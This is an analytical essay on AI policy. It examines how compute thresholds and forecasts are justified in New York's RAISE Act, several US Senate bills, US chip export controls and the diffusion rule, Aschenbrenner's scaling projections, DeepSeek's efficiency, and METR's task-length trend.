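New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

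New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, with the same compute threshold, counting method and $500 million revenue test. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to IRMI, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law, but it cannot change the threshold.

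The finding about catastrophic risk is also nearly identical to California's but omits the examples. It mentions "concern" about what advanced systems could do, without citing a growth rate, a date or a study. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* argues for urgency partly by quoting a recent report's warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", which implies a deadline without specifying one.

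### Three bills in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Both had questioned Amodei at the 2023 hearing. Their bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy testing programme. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

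The bill has a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion, instead of findings, and it calls for a testing programme "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". This is the boldest forecast in any of the threshold bills, but the drafters put it in a subordinate clause, as though it were already agreed. They quoted nobody, cited no data and gave no date for reaching that level.

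The forecast matters less than it might because the bill's purpose is to gather evidence, and funding research into whether a trend exists shouldn't require proof of the trend first. The department would have to report to Congress on the observed relationship between computing resources and "AI system performance or emergent capabilities", and propose rules that account for better algorithms. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to study the curves before Congress decided on permanent regulation.

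The drafters were less flexible about the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The department might also have struggled with the workload, since the bill provides no new money. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 24 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028.

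Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted the mandatory tests with companies' earlier voluntary commitments. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) was sceptical, calling the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would face penalties for withholding information. The blog predicted that it was certain to become active regulation. No evidence supports that prediction, though the bill does require the department to draw up options as drastic as nationalisation.

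In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and keep electricity bills down. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill's findings consist almost entirely of statements by executives and scientists. They include no scaling study and no series of compute figures, although the bill's main effect would be to limit compute. Their only figures about computing infrastructure concern one site that Mark Zuckerberg's company is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

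In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no forecasts, quotations, trends or compute threshold.

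Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by capability rather than compute. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition in S. 2938 is stricter. It requires a system to match people in most domains, work autonomously for long periods and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. A capability test avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy, but it needs a clear boundary, especially when the penalty is prison. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. The objection is partly fair, because the summary does not specify how many tasks make "a broad range" or whose performance sets the human standard.

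| Bill | Claim about future AI | Basis given | What the bill applies to | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | May have the potential to create new threats | None | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A state agency, for the compute figure |
| SB 53 | Could pose catastrophic risks, later perhaps from smaller models too | Expert report and hearings | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for firms with revenue above $500 million | The Legislature |
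| RAISE Act, as amended | Could pose catastrophic risks | Unspecified "concern" | The same as SB 53 | The legislature |
| S. 2938 | Is advancing toward human-level capabilities | None | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| S. 4214 | Mass job losses, surveillance, possible extinction | Quotations | AI data centres | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary | Systems with superintelligent abilities, and advanced AI during the pause | Not specified in the summary |

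### When a finding quotes a person

The first finding in S. 4214 is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences". Strictly, this is a claim about what people have said. A critic could dispute it by showing that the bill misquotes someone, but not by showing that the warnings are wrong.

The forecasts inside the quotations vary a great deal in how far anyone could test them.

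| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work | 12 to 18 months | People still doing most of that work after the deadline |
| Jim Farley, Ford | AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs | A decade | Smaller job losses by then |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "could" displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years | Very little, because of the "could" |
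| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | A 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity | None | Nothing decisive, since survival is the likelier outcome on this estimate |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI and robots will replace all jobs | None | Nothing, without a deadline |

Even the forecasts with deadlines are hard to score from the bill, because its list does not include the date each one was made. Suleyman's forecast for "the next 12 to 18 months", for example, has no starting date. If the period began when Sanders introduced the bill, it would end between March and September 2027. The drafters did date their estimate of Musk's fortune, which they put at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction of this Act".

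Critics can check a published curve much more thoroughly than a quotation. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points behind Hoffmann's formula, refit it and found a specific error. Lohn and Musser calculated when OpenAI's 2018 trend would become unaffordable. A critic of a quotation can question the speaker's record, reasons and motives, but has no calculation to repeat. The quotation also stays in the bill even if the speaker later changes their mind. In 2023, Amodei gave the Senate growth rates that others could check against later estimates, but the sentence of his quoted in S. 4214 appears without any reasoning.

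There are still good reasons to quote people. Sanders is worried largely about jobs, and no scaling law predicts unemployment. The heads of AI companies know about unreleased models and future plans that outsiders cannot measure. Their calls for regulation are also somewhat credible because regulation might cost them money, although their predictions of enormous change may help them attract investment. Even with a curve, someone has to judge what a lower loss means for the public.

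The drafters may also have had political reasons for quoting executives. A voter can understand a warning from a famous executive without knowing what a FLOP is, and opponents in the industry would find it awkward to dismiss their own leaders. A quotation also doesn't go out of date as a growth rate does. Sanders often lists the speakers' wealth, which suggests that he also quotes them to show who stands to gain from AI.

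But the quotations do not all support what the bill would do. According to the findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Sanders's moratorium would begin as soon as the bill became law, whatever other countries did. The export ban might put pressure on other countries, but it would not meet either man's condition. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, not to stop building data centres. A company could comply with the moratorium while training a larger model in a data centre it already had.

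## US chip export controls and the case for a compute lead

When Sanders proposed an export ban alongside his moratorium, the United States already restricted exports of AI chips, but it did so to stay ahead of China, which was nearly the opposite of his reason. The argument for those controls starts from the premise that AI improves as training compute grows. Compute requires advanced chips, and only the US and a few allies can make them or the machines that produce them. A government that controls the chips can therefore slow a rival's progress in AI.

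### Compute above data

In August 2020, Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown researcher who later became a White House adviser on AI, gave officials a simple framework in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Machine learning systems, he wrote, use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. He called these three components the AI triad.

Policymakers often compared data to oil, and China had plenty of data. In a Foreign Affairs article that summer, republished by Al Majalla as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan argued that they had neglected compute, where the US and its allies had a structural advantage. The US, Japan and the Netherlands controlled more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China imported 84% of its chips. He suggested restricting exports of chips or of the equipment used to make them.

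Buchanan's evidence included GPT-3 and OpenAI's finding that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That growth had slowed sharply by 2020, but his argument depended on compute being essential and hard to get, not on how fast its use grew. The rising costs that slowed the trend also made compute harder to get. He was less sure that China would stay dependent on Western chips. Cutting them off could help China build its own industry, so he thought controls on chipmaking equipment were more promising.

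The scaling laws support a modest version of this argument, in which a country with less compute falls behind but is not shut out. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a country held to a tenth of its rival's compute would train models with about 12% higher loss. The gap is easier to judge as a delay. If both countries' compute grows fivefold a year, the one behind reaches its rival's present compute in 17 months. If better methods also double the effect of its compute every nine months, it matches its rival's present performance in 11 months. Even if its compute stopped growing, better methods alone would bring it to that performance in about 30 months.

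Buchanan described the policy in similar terms in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025. He said the best defence of a compute lead is that "it buys us time", and that a country that fails to use the time gets "zero points".

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it presumed that it would refuse most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was already using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens, and it cited China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the chips in such ways. The bureau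 mentioned AI repeatedly, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its statement of reasons contains no scaling law, growth rate or forecast of what larger models would do.

According to Buchanan, scaling research mattered a great deal behind the scenes. He told ChinaTalk that the 2020 paper by Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues "put real math behind the intuition" that compute drives AI, and that the paper and GPT-3 together convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration. He also said that the controls made sense without any assumption about human-level AI, because the military uses were real.

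This account comes from a participant who was proud of the policy and who disclosed that he now advises Anthropic. But his 2020 article supports it, because he was already proposing chip controls on the grounds that compute drives AI. The scaling laws seem to explain why officials concentrated on chips, but the published rule justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance. The controls would therefore still have had a purpose if scaling had stopped working, but the public had no scaling premise to examine.

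The controls measured the speed of individual chips, unlike the American and European thresholds for models, which count total operations. The main measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. In 2022 the limit applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections but much the same computing speed.

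A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as it wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It stopped using connection speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, a chip's performance relative to its area, so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller chips. Buchanan says he would have used that measure in 2022 if he could do it again.

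The 2023 rule was also more explicit about AI. The agency was now worried about chips that could train "frontier AI models" for uses such as automatic target recognition and cyberattacks. It still made no numerical forecast, but model size had become part of its official case for the controls.

### Model weights in the diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, were almost entirely cut off. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Governments that made security agreements with the US could raise their cap to 100,000, according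 to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training compute without needing the chips, so a chip embargo achieves less if the weights can leave the country. The agency required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the threshold Biden had used for domestic reporting. It considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would generally refuse licences for exports to non-allied countries, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

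Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting them when anyone could already download a stronger model. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved. In January 2025 it covered no publicly available model, because the first one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Grok 3, came out the following month.

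The Bureau of Industry and Security was cautious about scaling, writing that improvements "may continue as AI developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models". In the next sentence, it reported without a similar qualification that government experts had determined that better models "will enable malicious actors" to do things that pose profound risks. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, dropped the caution about scaling in the bureau's announcement, where he said AI "will only grow more powerful".

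The chip caps would have let a country train a model of the kind whose weights the US would not let it import. An H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, performs about 989 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, the 50,000 allowed under the cap would reach the weight threshold of 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks. The caps would have mattered more for later models, since one needing fifty times as many operations would have taken the same chips nearly ten years. The caps make sense on the assumption that the models worth worrying about would be much bigger than those of 2025.

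Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the threshold in a public comment (Kanan, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). He wrote that the rule wrongly assumed "that scaling models automatically leads to something dangerous". The agency's claim was weaker, since a proxy can be useful without always being right. But under Heim and Koessler's principle, a crude measure should trigger only light duties, which excludes a presumption of refusal.

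### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

The export control rules contain hardly any numerical projections. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published such projections in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series from June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

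He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added another half. He then compared the years after GPT-4 with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
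| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. He did not include these changes in the total. His best guess of five orders of magnitude means 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size.

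Aschenbrenner's sum is reasonable, and its range is wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, since the low and high ends differ by a factor of a thousand. The weak step is his last, the inference that an equal number of orders of magnitude will bring an equal jump in ability. The scaling laws don't imply this. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, the five orders of magnitude leading up to GPT-4's training compute lower the loss by 0.68, and the next five lower it by only 0.12. A small difference in loss may still accompany a large difference in ability, as it did with Chinchilla and Gopher. But Aschenbrenner was extrapolating from a single earlier jump, which he measured on a scale of school grades he had devised himself.

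His forecasts have nevertheless done well so far. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is somewhat faster than the 0.5 he projected. Grok 4 used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, also slightly ahead of his projection. He predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades, so in subjects with checkable answers his prediction was, if anything, too cautious.

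The prediction about AI researchers has a year left to come true. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task from its own work. The models relied too much on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They would have to improve a good deal in 2027 for the prediction to come true, though it would be rash to rule that out.

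Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to start its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI its leading recommendation. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies and priority access to supplies. Aschenbrenner's essay plausibly influenced the commission, since the ideas are clearly similar and the essay had circulated widely in Washington by then. But there is no direct evidence of this. The recommendation doesn't cite the essay, and people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years. Congress has not created such a programme. The Trump administration also compared its Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but that programme is meant to apply AI to scientific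 research.

The value of export controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic argued that the "strategic window" for controls was now, because powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. If that is right, a 17-month delay could determine which country builds it first. If powerful AI is 20 years away, the same delay matters little, and the controls give China two decades to build its own chip industry. Aschenbrenner did not think chips would be enough. He thought stealing algorithmic secrets was China's most likely way to stay competitive, and spent much of the essay urging AI companies to improve their security.

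### What DeepSeek's models showed

The case for a compute lead had its first public test when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that came close to leading American models on many benchmarks. V3, a language model, came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, followed in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

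Much of the shock came from the $5.576 million that DeepSeek's technical report gave as the cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips, of which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000. Some commentators nevertheless compared the cost of this one training run with American companies' entire budgets, which cover all the costs of running a laboratory.

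Training operations are a fairer comparison than dollars. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, applied to the active parameters, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier with 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over eleven times as much, and V3 outscored it on most tests. DeepSeek did save compute, but part of the saving reflects Meta's choice of a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token, so the gap between the two models overstates how far DeepSeek was ahead of the field.

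Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be more efficient. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek, for example, reserved 20 of each H800 chip's 132 processing units for communication to cope with the chip's slow connections. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, though Nvidia stood to profit from looser controls.

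Defenders had two replies. First, DeepSeek could legally buy the H800 after the 2022 rule and before the 2023 rule, so V3 showed a flaw in how the first rule measured chips but could not show whether the corrected rule worked. Second, efficiency multiplies compute. If a new method makes every chip ten times as productive, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute, and DeepSeek had published its methods for everyone to use. Amodei made this second argument in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that algorithmic progress was cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year, which made V3 roughly in line with expectations, and argued that companies spend such savings on better models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supported the defenders' case in a July 2024 interview, saying that money had never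 been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The second reply is a good argument for a compute lead, but it does little to defend the reasons published for the controls in 2022. Having better models than China depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute, which shared methods don't change. Keeping China from using AI to recognise targets or monitor its citizens depends instead on how good China's own models are, and a model good enough for those jobs doesn't get worse at them when American models improve. DeepSeek's models therefore weakened the case for denying China these uses much more than the case for a lead.

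### Rescission and chip sales

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the earlier debate as one between a side that wanted to preserve America's compute advantage and a side that feared for economic growth and US technology leadership abroad. The Commerce Department took up the second side's concerns, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Its stated reasons did not dispute that capability follows compute. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had predicted that allies such as Poland would bitterly resent that status.

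Officials immediately stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The controls on China stayed in place. The Commerce Department issued guidance with the rescission, telling exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts because these might supply enough chips to train models for countries of concern (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*). This guidance still relied on the premise about compute, but it did not specify a number of operations.

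In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and in July it allowed sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That goal conflicts with keeping a compute lead, because every chip that keeps a Chinese developer dependent on Nvidia also adds to China's compute.

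In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. He cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and said the sales would be subject to conditions that protected national security. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure that the government had capped at 4,800 in 2022.

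According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China was expected to make in 2026. Together, a million H200s running at a third of their rated speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in three and a half days, and could repeat Grok 4's training in under three weeks. This is an upper limit on the computing power available for one training run, because Chinese companies would divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. Still, a government that put a high value on a compute lead would have wanted a lot in return for allowing the sales.

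The premise still had supporters in June 2026, when David Feith's testimony to Congress, *AI American Dream*, called compute "likely" the decisive factor in the competition with China because frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. The two positions are compatible because Feith's claim was about who leads, and a country can develop advanced AI without leading.

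### Renting chips abroad

Export controls can keep chips out of a country, but companies there can still "dial in remotely" to chips elsewhere, which Lennart Heim contrasted with missiles in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China. It required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned data centres, but Chinese companies could still rent chips from non-Chinese owners. The diffusion rule would also have closed this loophole, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, so rescinding the rule left it open.

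The administration returned to the problem 18 months later with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Of the policy changes since 2022, this one follows most directly from the argument about scaling. A rule meant only to control where American hardware ends up would not need to cover Chinese companies that rent computing time in other countries. The rule is also in tension with the H200 decision, since the same government now restricts Chinese access to chips abroad while allowing chip sales to China.

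According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. This early report is better evidence on whether the premise is true than a comparison of DeepSeek with Meta, because Moonshot would keep the same engineers and methods and lose only compute. But the report is second-hand, and a company hoping for looser rules has a motive to exaggerate the harm. If it is accurate, it fits the arithmetic of the scaling laws quite well, because Moonshot would still build its next model but release it months later.

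## The task-length trend and the record of pretraining loss

The argument for chip controls rests on curves of compute, which measure what developers put into a model. Since March 2025, much of the public argument about AI has started instead from a curve of results, which shows the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published that curve and has since revised it. In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text. That measure had hardly changed for three years and then improved very quickly. The two curves sped up at different times, so we can't safely infer one from the other.

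### How METR measures task length

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

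METR got most of these times by hiring skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averaging their successful attempts. The researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of β.

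The models' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β has a 12% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. If its successor has twice the 50% horizon and the same β, the chance of completing a task at the old horizon rises from 50% to 64%, an improvement that few people would call twice as good.

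A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

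GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line on which the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the line, in what they described as a naive extrapolation, and found that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

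### A faster doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks caused much of this change. Two versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new set and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend line steeper.

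METR's best estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was about 12 hours. The table extrapolates two years forward from that figure.

| Doubling time | Models it comes from | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | In working months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019 | 11x | 130 hours | 0.8 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 48x | 570 hours | 3.4 |
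| 89 days | Since 2024 | 300x | 3,500 hours | 21 |

All three rows use METR's data and differ only in how far back the line starts, yet an AI that can do three weeks of work has very different consequences from one that can do nearly two years of it. The value being extrapolated is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even with a doubling time of exactly 131 days, the result could be between 250 and 3,100 hours.

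So far the faster rates have been more accurate. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The seven-month trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she adjusted upwards in case progress was speeding up. Opus 4.6 reached about half her figure within weeks, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

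The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Spending on this training could grow very fast while it was a small share of the budget. The commentary predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a large share.

### Few long tasks and a sensitive curve

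The newest models' horizons matter most for policy but are the least reliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. Five tasks take 16 hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In a technical note of March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on its own choices. The note followed a correction to the software that fits the curve, where an error had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter or so. It found several other choices that mattered, mostly for Opus 4.6:

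- Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, but raised some 80% horizons by as much as 100%.
- Leaving out tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.
- Allowing for errors in the human times might reduce it by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of this.

In one test in the note, METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. When there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, a handful of failures on short ones can add hours to the estimate.

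The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend line. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift a forecast date by only 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days.

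This defence assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so the trend since 2023 begins in the easier range and probably overstates how fast models were improving at that point. But growth continued beyond that range, and the horizon still doubled about every four months between o3 in April 2025, at about two hours on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 ten months later.

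### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, unlike the work in most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But performance on the messier tasks improved about as fast as on the less messy ones, and showed no sign of levelling off. METR later found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It has also found exponential growth in horizons outside software, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

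Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the most pointed version of this criticism, using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's AI use. Naam estimated that the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models by September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios put both companies' real horizons at around 10 minutes.

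Much of this gap comes from the 26.7-hour figure, which Naam converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR did not measure it. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, it would have grown to only three and a half hours by September, which is still about 20 times the companies' figures.

A finding in METR's 2025 paper may explain most of the rest. When METR tried its method on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. METR also times its usual tasks on people new to the problem. If OpenAI and Google staff count hours of their own expert time, a two-hour METR horizon corresponds to only about 7 to 24 minutes of it. The trend can therefore be sound and still badly mislead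 a reader who pictures an experienced employee's working day.

METR has tried to extend its measurements in the same direction by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

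### What survived in the retelling

Many more people saw the graph than its caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people’s first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, considered it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

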